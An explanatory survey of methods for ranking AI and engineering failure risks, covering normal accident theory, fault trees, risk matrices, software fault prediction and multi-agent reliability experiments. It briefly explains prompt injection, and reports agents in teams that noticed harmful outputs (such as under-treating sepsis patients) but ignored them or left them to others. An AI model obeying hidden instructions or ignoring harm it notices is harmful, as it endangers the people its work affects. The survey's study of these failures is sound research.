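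However, the extremes cannot always be identified. When Mogstad and colleagues used noisier estimates, based on families who moved between areas, they could not exclude any of the 50 areas from the top five. Among all 741 areas, they could rarely tell whether an area was above or below the middle, except in parts of the Southeast and the Great Plains. Census tracts, which have 2,500 to 7,500 residents, were too small for any useful ranking.

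AI failures are easier to rank reliably by sector than by individual deployment context because sectors have longer records, but a sector average can hide the context that needs attention. Mogstad and colleagues likewise note that merging areas into states would probably give a clearer ranking, but one less useful to a family deciding where to live.

The method of calculating the intervals also matters. In 1996, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter proposed measuring uncertainty in ranks by resampling the data many times, and the publishers of the international school tests have used a similar procedure. Mogstad and colleagues show that this method can fall short of the stated confidence level when there are more than two entries, and that it does badly when true values are close. Each simulated ranking starts from estimates that already contain chance errors, so an entry that came first by luck tends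 to stay near the top. The clinic study's simulations have the same weakness, so its intervals may have been too narrow.

### When rare disasters dominate the loss

Ranking by expected loss can require far more data than ranking by failure rate. Suppose context X has 100 losses a year of $10,000 each, or $1 million in total. Context Y has a 1% chance each year of a single $1 billion loss, so its expected loss is $10 million a year, ten times as much.

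No ten-year record can give an accurate figure for Y's average annual loss. The chance that Y has no loss in ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so in roughly nine decades out of ten, the record will show $10 million of losses from X and none from Y. In the remaining decade, Y's recorded losses will average at least $100 million a year, which is ten times too high.

A long period without a disaster doesn't help much either. Y costs less than X only if its yearly chance of disaster is below 0.1%. To show that with 95% confidence, an analyst would need about 3,000 years of data without a disaster. Three hundred companies could provide that in a decade, but only if their disasters were independent. If they all used the same underlying model, they might provide little more evidence than one company.

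Real losses come in many sizes, and a common model for heavy tails is the Pareto distribution. Above some minimum m, the chance that a loss exceeds s is

(m / s)ᵃ

A smaller exponent, a, means a heavier tail. If a is above 1, the average loss is am / (a − 1), where m is the minimum loss. Otherwise, the average is infinite. With a minimum of $10,000, an exponent of 1.2 gives an average loss of $60,000, and the worst 1% of losses make up 46% of the total. An exponent of 1.1 gives an average of $110,000. An exponent estimated from 50 losses would typically be off by about 0.17, so 50 losses are too few to tell these two exponents apart or even to show that the average is finite.

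Capping each loss makes the comparison easier. An insurer that pays at most $10 million per loss would expect to pay $100,000 a year for Y and $1 million for X, so it could correctly rank X as the more expensive context. But the cap leaves out 99% of the harm from a disaster in Y, which someone else would have to bear.

### What near misses can add

Disasters often have warning events. A near miss could have caused harm but did not, perhaps because a person stepped in. A precursor completes part of the sequence leading to a disaster. Both happen more often than disasters do, so they can add data when few disasters have been recorded.

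Suppose a disaster in Y happens only when an AI system issues a dangerous command and a human reviewer misses it. The system issues 50 such commands a year and reviewers miss one in 5,000, so the yearly risk is 50/5,000, or 1%. After ten years the company has seen about 500 near misses, enough to estimate the yearly rate of dangerous commands to within about 9%.

The company knows much less about the reviewers. If they caught all 500 commands, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that they miss fewer than about one in 170. If they missed one in 170, a disaster would happen every three or four years. The company could learn more by planting harmless test commands, but it would need about 15,000 tests without a miss to show that the reviewers miss fewer than one in 5,000.

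Splitting the sequence into more steps reduces the testing needed. If there are two automated checks, and one misses 1 in 50 commands while the other misses 1 in 100, a few hundred tests of each can roughly estimate those rates. If the checks fail independently, both will miss 1 in 5,000 commands. But if they use the same model, the second might miss half of the commands that the first one missed. One in 100 would then get through, and the company should expect a disaster every two years instead of every hundred.

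Ranking contexts by near misses can also put them in the wrong order. A context with 200 near misses a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of escalating into a disaster, is safer than one with 50 a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Ranking by near misses works only if the chance of escalation is similar everywhere or if analysts can estimate it for each context.

Differences in reporting distort near-miss counts too, because staff who catch an error may correct it without recording it. To compare two hospitals by their near misses, an analyst would need to know what share each hospital records.

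## How reliability engineers rank designs before they fail

A new AI system has no past incidents to count or adjust for chance. Engineers have long had the same problem with new designs for reactors, refineries and spacecraft. They rank these designs by how the parts connect and what they know about each part.

### Complexity and coupling

The best-known theory of this kind grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow classifies systems on two dimensions. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot easily follow. Typical signs are components that serve several functions, feedback loops, and instruments that give only indirect information. A system is tightly coupled if it has little slack, so its steps cannot be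 delayed or reordered and have few substitutes.

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, space missions |
| Loosely coupled | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities |

Perrow predicts that systems in the top right cell will have "system accidents", in which several small failures interact and spread before anyone understands them. Three Mile Island had four failures, three of which had happened before, and operators could have handled any one of them on its own. Failures in a university can also interact in surprising ways, but people have time to find a substitute teacher or reverse a decision. When a dam fails, the damage spreads quickly, but engineers can understand the cause.

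Perrow's theory ranks systems only by how prone they are to system accidents. He considers accidents caused by the failure of a single component far more common. He also doesn't count Chernobyl, Bhopal or the Challenger space shuttle disaster as system accidents, because they resulted from large, avoidable mistakes. A ranking by all accidents could therefore differ from his.

The two dimensions are also poor guides to severity. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic. None turned out that way because other conditions were missing, such as a large population nearby that had no warning.

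An AI assistant that drafts emails for a person to send is loosely coupled, because the person can stop and correct a mistake. A group of AI agents that act on each other's results and place orders immediately is more complex and more tightly coupled. By Perrow's reasoning, the group should have more system accidents, and experiments with teams of agents can test this directly.

### A test on oil refineries

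Few researchers have tested the theory on a set of comparable systems. The main exception is Frederick Wolf's work on oil refineries, which Wolf (2001) published as *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries*. Wolf studied 36 refineries that operated between 1992 and 1997, and measured a refinery's complexity by the number of different states it could be in:

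C = ∏ Qᵢⱼₖ

Here Qᵢⱼₖ is the number of possible states of quantity k (such as pressure or temperature) at control point j of process unit i, and the formula multiplies these numbers together for the whole plant. Wolf treated continuous processes as tightly coupled and batch processes as more loosely coupled, since a batch can usually wait.

Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous materials, and more fires and explosions. Perrow's theory implies this ranking, although Wolf counted ordinary component failures as well as system accidents.

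The index is suitable for ranking refineries but not for saying how many times riskier one is than another. A small plant might have two units, each with two control points. If operators track two quantities at each point, and each quantity can be low, normal or high, the plant has 3⁸, or 6,561, possible states. Adding a third unit of the same kind raises the number to 531,441, 81 times as many, although the plant has only 50% more equipment.

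The example also shows why exposure matters. A larger refinery has more pipes and valves that can leak, so it would probably have more releases even if complexity made no difference.

Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01) between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases. Wolf suggested that managers can tighten coupling through budget decisions, whatever the manufacturing process requires. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which also covered 70 refineries over those years, found no significant relationship between releases and capital spending on health, environment and safety. Two refineries with the same design can therefore differ in risk for reasons that a plant diagram doesn't show.

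### The difficulty of scoring complexity

Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow defines his concepts so poorly that it is unclear what the theory covers. Wolf's index avoids some of this vagueness, but only for refineries.

In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Sammarco looked for measures that would work for software. Sammarco drew each system's requirements as a network of dependencies and calculated 15 measures from it, including the number of independent paths through the network. A simple chain of four points has one path, while a more connected network of four points can have five. Thirty-two people then operated a more complex and a less complex version of a simulated lighting control system. They found the more complex version harder to predict, observe and use, and five of the 15 measures correlated with their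 ratings. The experiment measured people's perceptions, so it doesn't show that any of the five can predict accidents.

Analysts also risk classifying a system after learning how safe it is. Perrow lists air transport, including traffic control, as complex and tightly coupled. Other researchers have cited US air traffic control as evidence that such systems can operate with very few accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that air traffic control is neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, because its designers divided the airspace into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart. They may be right, but if analysts can reclassify every safe system as loosely coupled, no safety record can count against Perrow's theory.

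Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that a long period without an accident does not rule out a future one, and that analysts can often draw a system's boundary to include or exclude a given accident. A ranking of many systems is easier to test than a claim that one system will eventually fail, as long as analysts set the boundaries and scores before looking at the accident records.

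### Fault trees and importance measures

Fault trees describe a single design in more detail. The analyst starts with an unwanted outcome and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. If an outcome requires two independent events, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either of two unlikely events is enough, the analyst can add their probabilities with very little error.

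Consider an invented hospital that uses an AI model to recommend drug doses. A dangerous dose can reach a patient in two ways:

- The model recommends a dangerous dose (1 in 1,000 prescriptions) and an automated check misses it (1 in 10,000). The probability of both is 0.1 in a million.
- A nurse enters the wrong weight (1 in 10,000) and the pharmacist who checks patient details misses it (1 in 20). The probability of both is 5 in a million.

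The total is 5.1 in a million. Nuclear engineers use importance measures to rank the parts of such a tree. The Fussell–Vesely importance of a component is the share of the total risk that involves its failure. Its risk achievement worth is how many times higher the risk would be if the component never worked.

| Safeguard | Fussell–Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's check | 98% | 20 |
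| Automated check | 2% | 197 |

The two measures rank the safeguards in opposite orders because one measures how much a safeguard's failures contribute to present risk and the other measures how much the risk would rise without that safeguard. The hospital can reduce its present risk most by improving the pharmacist's check. But if someone switched off the automated check, the risk would rise almost 200-fold, so an inspector should make sure it is still running. Guidance for US nuclear plants commonly treats a component as significant if its Fussell–Vesely importance is above 0.5% or its risk achievement worth is above 2, which would include both safeguards here.

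### Relative and absolute risk

Engineers often say that these models are more reliable for comparing risks than for estimating how large they are. An early example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which used fault trees to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but it recommended using the method more widely to set priorities. The group noted that regulators were paying too little attention to small coolant leaks, disturbances in normal operation and human error, which were all important sources of risk. The accident at Three Mile Island six months later involved all three.

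One success doesn't prove the general claim, and whether that claim holds depends on the type of error. The table below gives failures per million uses for two hypothetical designs.

| | Design A | Design B | B's risk divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| True rates if every estimate is five times too low | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| True rates if the model omits a cause that adds 10 to both | 11 | 14 | 1.3 |
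| True rates if the model omits a cause that adds 10 to A only | 11 | 4 | 0.4 |

An error that multiplies the totals for designs A and B by the same number doesn't change their ratio, but omitting a cause of failure can. If the omitted cause affects both designs equally, B is still riskier, but by a much smaller ratio than the model predicts. If it affects only A, the order can reverse.

An error in the estimated failure rate of a shared component may not cancel out when two designs are compared. If the hospital's pharmacist misses one wrong weight in four instead of the estimated one in 20, the hospital's total risk is about five times the estimate. But if only a tenth of a second hospital's estimated risk depends on the same pharmacist, its total rises by 40%.

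Accidents have exposed causes of failure that analysts had omitted. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled several safety systems at once, an example of common-cause failure.

Omissions are a particular problem for AI because researchers keep discovering new ways for it to fail. One is prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or message. Before anyone knew about this, an analyst comparing an assistant that reads incoming mail with one that sees only its owner's notes would have underestimated only the first one's risk, and so might have ranked them in the wrong order.

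Analysts can at least calculate how much risk an omitted cause would have to add to reverse the ranking. In the table, it would have to add more than three failures per million to A alone. If B's estimated risk were 400 per million, the omitted cause would have to add more than 399.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways each part of a design could fail, then considers the effects of each failure and how likely someone is to notice it in time. In the traditional version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

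The scores are ordinal, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying ordinal scores can therefore put risks in the wrong order, as with these two invented failures of an AI system that pays invoices.

| | Pays a fraudster | Pays a supplier twice |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | $1 million (score 10) | $1,000 (score 4) |
| Occurrence | 1 in 10,000 invoices (score 2) | 1 in 100 invoices (score 6) |
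| Chance that staff miss it | 10% (score 4) | 10% (score 4) |
| Risk priority number | 80 | 96 |
| Expected loss per invoice | $10 | $1 |

The double payment has the higher risk priority number, but the fraud costs ten times as much on average. In this example, each step on a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by about 3.2. Scores on scales like these are logarithms, so the team should add them, which is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The totals would be 16 for the fraud and 14 for the double payment, which correctly ranks the fraud first.

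In 2019, American and German carmakers' associations replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook with a table of score combinations that gives most weight to severity. The table prevents a frequent nuisance from outranking a rare disaster merely because its scores have a larger product, but ranking by severity first is not the same as ranking by expected loss.

No formula can correct inaccurate scores. Detection may be especially easy to misjudge for AI. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A team that assumed its monitors would catch nearly everything could give many failures too low a detection score.

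### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with categories of frequency on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. Companies and public bodies use these grids widely because they require little data.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (not the statistician behind the survival model) published the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, in 2008. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs get the same rating even when one risk is far larger, and the smaller risk can even get the higher rating. Different people can also rate the same risk differently when its consequences are uncertain.

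A risk matrix can do worse than chance. For example, a grid might measure frequency and severity from 0 to 1, divide each at 0.5, and rate a hazard low if both are below 0.5, medium if one is above, and high if both are. Suppose that more frequent hazards are less severe, so that frequency is always 0.75 minus severity.

| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
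| P | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| Q | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Medium |
| R | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |

Every hazard on that line rated low has a larger expected loss than every hazard rated medium, so dealing with the medium risks first would be worse than choosing at random. AI failures may well follow a similar pattern, since minor errors are common and disasters are rare.

Defenders of the matrix accept much of the mathematics but dispute its practical importance. In *What's right with risk matrices?*, the risk consultant Julian Talbot argues that matrices help groups discuss risks and focus on the most serious ones, and that the discussion is often more useful than the rating. This is a good reason to use a matrix in a meeting, but it doesn't show that the matrix ranks the risks correctly.

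*Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) recommends giving risk matrices logarithmic scales, on which each category might cover values ten times larger than the one before. Cells with similar expected losses then lie along diagonals, and the designer can give each diagonal its own rating. Hazards in the same cell can still differ in expected loss by a factor of almost 100. As a result, a hazard can have up to ten times the expected loss of another that is one diagonal higher, but it always has a smaller expected loss than a hazard two diagonals higher. *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (Duijm, 2015) suggests plotting risks on continuous scales, which avoids forcing different values into the same cell.

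Too many entries in the top category can also make a ranking useless. According to Dulac and colleagues, the space shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could lead to the loss of the vehicle, although some had backups. At any time, more than 3,000 waivers allowed the shuttle to fly with potential problems that NASA had not completely resolved. The top category showed which parts could cause a disaster, but not which ones engineers should examine first.

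### Predicting faults in software

Software engineers have tested their rankings much more thoroughly because large programs have thousands of files and new versions appear several times a year. They can predict which files will have the most faults in the next release, then count the faults that testers and users find. These predictions use past faults as well as the structure of the code, so they need more data than a fault tree.

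Graves, Karr and colleagues studied a large, long-lived software system in *Predicting fault incidence using software change history* (1998). They found that the number of times programmers had changed a module predicted its faults better than its length did. Their best model gave the most weight to large, recent changes.

The best-known test is by Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell (2005), in *Predicting the location and number of faults in large software systems*. They studied an inventory system with 17 quarterly releases and a second system with nine releases over two years. Their model estimates the expected number of faults in each file from features such as its length, age, programming language, recent changes and earlier faults:

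expected faults = exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a feature of the file and each β is the strength of its effect. Files with the same features can have different true rates, which follow a gamma distribution, as in the shrinkage example. One term multiplies the forecasts for all files in a release by the same factor, so it does not affect their ranking, like the baseline in a proportional hazards model.

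For each release, Ostrand and colleagues selected the 20% of files with the most predicted faults. These files contained between 71% and 92% of the faults, with an average of 83%. A random selection would contain 20% on average.

Much of this success came from file size. Ostrand and colleagues found that the longest 20% of files contained 73% of the faults in one system and 74% in the other. The full model did about ten percentage points better. They also ranked the inventory system's files by predicted faults per line of code, which treats code length as a form of exposure. The top 20% in this ranking held 62% of the faults but far less code, so testers would have had less to read.

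The results held up fairly well on a different kind of system. In *Looking for bugs in all the right places* (2006), the same team studied an automated telephone system whose developers released changes continuously instead of on a schedule. The best version of the model selected 20% of the files, and these contained nearly three quarters of the faults.

A fault-prediction model trained on one program often fails on another. Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues (2009), in *Cross-project defect prediction*, tried 622 combinations of 12 applications, using data from one to predict faults in another. Only 3.4% of the predictions met their standards for accuracy. A model built from Firefox worked for Internet Explorer, but not the other way around. Similarly, a ranking method that works for one company's AI systems may not work for another's.

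Uneven testing can also distort researchers' fault counts. In *Using Static Analysis to Determine Where to Focus Dynamic Testing Effort*, Ostrand and colleagues propose that testers concentrate on the files with the most predicted faults. Testers who follow this advice will probably find more faults in those files partly because they looked harder there. A fair test of the next ranking would then need to include some testing of low-ranked files.

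### Applications to AI

Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to AI, but work published in 2025 and 2026 has mostly proposed ways to score risks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) draws on methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors identify hazards systematically, trace the steps by which an AI system could cause harm, and estimate the likelihood and severity of each outcome. This makes their assumptions easier to examine, but many estimates depend on judgment.

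*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) groups AI vulnerabilities into 29 types, based on more than 1,200 incidents. It calculates a risk score by multiplying likelihood by impact and applying a function that gives extra weight to large risks. It then adjusts the score for the deployment context, regulation, technical weaknesses and the risk that remains after safeguards. Finally, it runs simulations with varying inputs to estimate how much the score could change.

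The simulations can show that two scores are too close to rank confidently, but they can't correct for a missing type of failure. Reporting bias can also skew the likelihoods if they depend on how often each failure appears in public databases. Muhammad and colleagues list a taxonomy, a scoring method and links to existing regulations among their contributions, but they don't list a test of whether the vulnerabilities with the highest scores go on to cause the most harm.

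Such a test would require consistent records from one period to the next. Sidhu and colleagues report that AI incidents still have no standard classification system. There is also no widely adopted system for recording near misses, though established high-risk industries routinely record them.

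## Experiments that compare AI system designs

Experimenters can test several designs with the same model on the same tasks, a comparison that companies' failure records rarely allow. Many of these experiments compare a single AI agent with a team of agents. Under Perrow's theory, the team should have more system accidents.

### One agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

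- In an independent team, the agents work separately and nobody checks their answers before combining them.
- In a decentralized team, the agents debate with one another.
- In a centralized team, a lead agent divides up the work and checks the results.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the other agents can also talk to one another.

All five designs had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. Kim and colleagues tested them with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, which made 260 combinations. The table gives the average failure rates for four of the six sets.

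| Tasks | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 65% | 45% | 39% | 37% | 40% |
| Office work | 37% | 44% | 34% | 38% | 38% |
| Software repair | 48% | 56% | 51% | 49% | 49% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 43% | 83% | 67% | 72% | 65% |

Teams did much better than a single agent at financial analysis because different agents could study news, company filings and business operations at the same time. In the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before, centralized teams split jobs of about three steps between several agents and used up their budget on messages.

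Kim and colleagues report that the designs kept nearly the same order across domains, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89. This statistic is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 0.89 means that about 94% of pairs agree. The failure rates above are hard to reconcile with that, because financial analysis and Minecraft planning agree on only three of the ten pairs of designs, which gives a τ of −0.4. But the independent team was still the worst kind of team on five of the six sets of tasks.

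In this work's best-known figures, independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. These are estimates of how much extra work poor coordination causes, based on the text the agents produce, and not ratios of failure rates. Across all the tasks, independent teams failed 63% of the time, centralized teams 54% and single agents 53%, so an independent team was about 1.2 times as likely to fail as a single agent.

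Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict which design would do best. It chose correctly for 87% of the combinations they had held back, compared with 20% for a random choice. However, those combinations came from the same six sets of tasks. The model had difficulty predicting success rates when they held back a whole set, so the 87% may not apply to a new kind of work.

Kim and colleagues' main rule is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set in software repair and command-line work. Their regression supports it less firmly, because after they allowed for having only six sets of tasks, they could still show that systems do better on tasks that suit a single agent, but not that the benefit of extra agents shrinks on those tasks. If the rule is right, better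 models will change how the designs rank, because a single agent will exceed 45% on more task sets. The newest models in the main experiment date from 2025.

### What goes wrong inside a team

Cemri and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 1,600 runs of agent teams on seven software frameworks and identified 14 types of failure, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their breakdown for a set of more than 200 runs. About 42% of failures came from the specification (such as ambiguous instructions or badly defined roles), 37% from misalignment between agents, and 21% from inadequate checking.

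These shares can't be used to rank designs, because a framework that rarely fails could have the same shares as one that fails constantly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* adds that an engineer can't tell from a system's design alone which of the 14 failure types is most likely.

Kim and colleagues compared types of error across designs. Single agents left out necessary context in 16% to 25% of cases, and centralized teams in 8%. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, occurred in 2% of cases in centralized teams and 12% in hybrid ones. A hybrid team may therefore be a poor choice where a misread message would cause serious problems, even though its overall failure rate is close to a centralized team's.

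Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models would solve these problems. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their argument that even organizations of sophisticated people can fail catastrophically if the structure is flawed. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which describes an early version of their work covering 150 tasks, reports that clearer roles and different ways of directing the agents were not enough either.

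### When no agent is responsible for the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from Anthropic, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and design. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treating just the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would bring the average to $1,445.

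The team had a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

The second task was to build a news recommender that would attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. The single agent was safer than the team for every model on both tasks, but ranking the models by the size of the gap on one task would have predicted their ranking on the other badly.

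Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, and when they noticed a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to someone else. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to 4 points.

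That adjustment may overstate the role of responsibility because the AI model that labeled the agents' behavior had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations. In the recommender task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Several obvious remedies, including peer review, safety-focused reviews and a group chat, were unreliable. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to give one programmer authority to fix safety problems anywhere in the program. In the sepsis task, this brought every model's team up to the level of a single agent. In the recommender task, it did the same for every model except Opus 4.6, whose team remained 8 points behind.

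The original team already had a manager, so it was centralized in Kim and colleagues' sense. But the manager could read the code but not change it, and was not specifically responsible for making the finished program safe. Two designs with the same structure can therefore carry different risks, depending on what the manager has to check and can change.

The safety scores also partly reflect a choice between conflicting goals. A program that treats fewer patients saves money, and Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's balance between these goals as the standard. The gap might be smaller at a hospital whose requirements conflict less.

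### Agents that work for different people

In the experiments so far, all the agents on a team shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different person but drew on the same resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and shared orders and bookings. They compared these teams with a single coordinating agent that served everyone.

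The coordinator did better than the team in all four settings. With the computing budget, teams using Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator achieved 64%. The gap was smaller in the software queue, where teams achieved 81% and the coordinator achieved 92%.

The clinic task compares five models. Agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. In some scenarios each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, and in others the facts came in over several calls. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

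| Model | Coordinator, several calls | Team, several calls | Coordinator, one call | Team, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93% | 57% | 97% | 93% |
| Opus 5 | 85% | 70% | 83% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76% | 68% | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70% | 45% | 90% | 90% |
| Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% | 89% | 85% |

The coordinator did better in all ten comparisons, although one difference was only 0.3 percentage points. The ranking of the models was much less stable. Among the teams, Opus 5 ranked first when the facts arrived over several calls and last when they arrived in a single call. A hospital could have used these results to choose a coordinator over a team, but not to choose a model for the team.

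The effect of communication between agents also depended on the setting. In the computing budget setting, Opus 5 teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best result, compared with 7% for those that could not. In the clinic, where all the agents could read shared patient notes, teams without messages did at least as well as teams with them for four of the five models.

The best remedy also varied by task. In the computing budget task, having a team lead improved results at every team size. In the orders and bookings tasks, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes and allowed only a lead to complete the purchase. With Opus 5, 47% of these reruns succeeded, but so did 46% of reruns with no change. This is regression to the mean, and without the unchanged reruns, the lead would have seemed to fix almost half of the failures. Requiring agents to read their messages before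 completing a purchase raised the success rate to 73%.

Agents can also fail together because they reason in similar ways. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between a service that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. If all nine choose the larger service, three requests are wasted and the smaller service is unused. In some groups, all the agents saw the same random number, and in others each agent received its own. With two of the models, groups whose agents had separate numbers completed more jobs, although the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions. Testing the agents one at a time would therefore not have revealed the difference.

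### Whether an agent fails the same task twice

Two agents with the same failure rate can fail in very different patterns. Suppose one always fails the same fifth of its tasks, while the other has a one in five chance of failing any task. A company could give people the tasks that the first agent fails, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted each task five times, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks. If p is the share of successful attempts at a task, the consistency score for that task is

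(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if all attempts have the same result and 0 if half of them succeed. With many attempts, the first agent in the example would score 1 on average and the second 0.36.

More capable models were not reliably more consistent, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their attempts vary more. The consistency formula may also explain part of the result. It gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every attempt, so a weak model can appear consistent by failing difficult tasks every time.

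The models ranked differently on other measures. The newest models broke the customer service rules less often, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Most models coped well when the experimenters made software tools fail, but some did noticeably worse when the experimenters reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. A company that expects unusual wording from its customers should not choose a model by its average score alone.

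Consistency also affects how quickly reliability falls when every attempt at a task has to succeed. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, who compared the task length at which a model succeeds half the time with the length at which it succeeds four times in a row half the time. The first was about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the second. It would be four times as long if every task had the same constant hazard rate and attempts were independent.

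### Longer tasks

METR measures a model by its 50% horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Under Ord's original assumption of a constant hazard, the 80% horizon should be about a third as long. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, recommended replacing it in February 2026 with a more flexible curve that Hamilton had fitted:

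chance of success = 2^−(t/h)ᵏ

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The hazard is constant when k is 1. Hamilton estimated k to be about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. The table shows the failure rates these values imply.

| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of the 50% horizon | 1% | 4% | 12% |
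| One tenth | 7% | 16% | 26% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 99.9% | 94% | 80% |

Two systems with the same 50% horizon but different values of k can rank in opposite orders on short and long tasks. If two systems have the same k, the one with the longer 50% horizon is more reliable at every task length. Ord notes that k changed little as models improved, so a ranking by 50% horizon should hold for most other task lengths too. However, Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which Ord found puzzling.

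A company can use these curves to rank models even if, as Zhao objects, they can't show how the hazard changes within a task. It only needs to know how often each model fails tasks of each length.

The curves are least certain where companies need high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours, the 99% horizon would be about 17 minutes with a constant hazard, but only about one minute if k is 0.6. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so estimates for much longer tasks depended heavily on the choice of curve.

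### Rare behavior at large scale

A test of 1,000 prompts will probably miss a dangerous answer that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, but a service that receives a million prompts will almost certainly produce it. Researchers can estimate this risk from a small test by using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

The tester first estimates how likely the model is to give a harmful answer to each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) then asks how likely it is that at least one of n prompts will have a risk above some threshold. If F is the share of prompts at or below the threshold, and the prompts are independent, that chance is

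1 − Fⁿ

If one prompt in 100,000 is above the threshold, the chance is 1% for 1,000 prompts and 63% for 100,000.

F is hard to estimate when no prompt in the test was above the threshold. One solution is to convert the risks into scores and assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel tail, in which each additional point makes a prompt rarer by the same factor. For example, if one prompt in ten scores above 2, one in 100 above 4 and one in 1,000 above 6, the tester can extend the pattern and expect one in 100,000 to score above 10.

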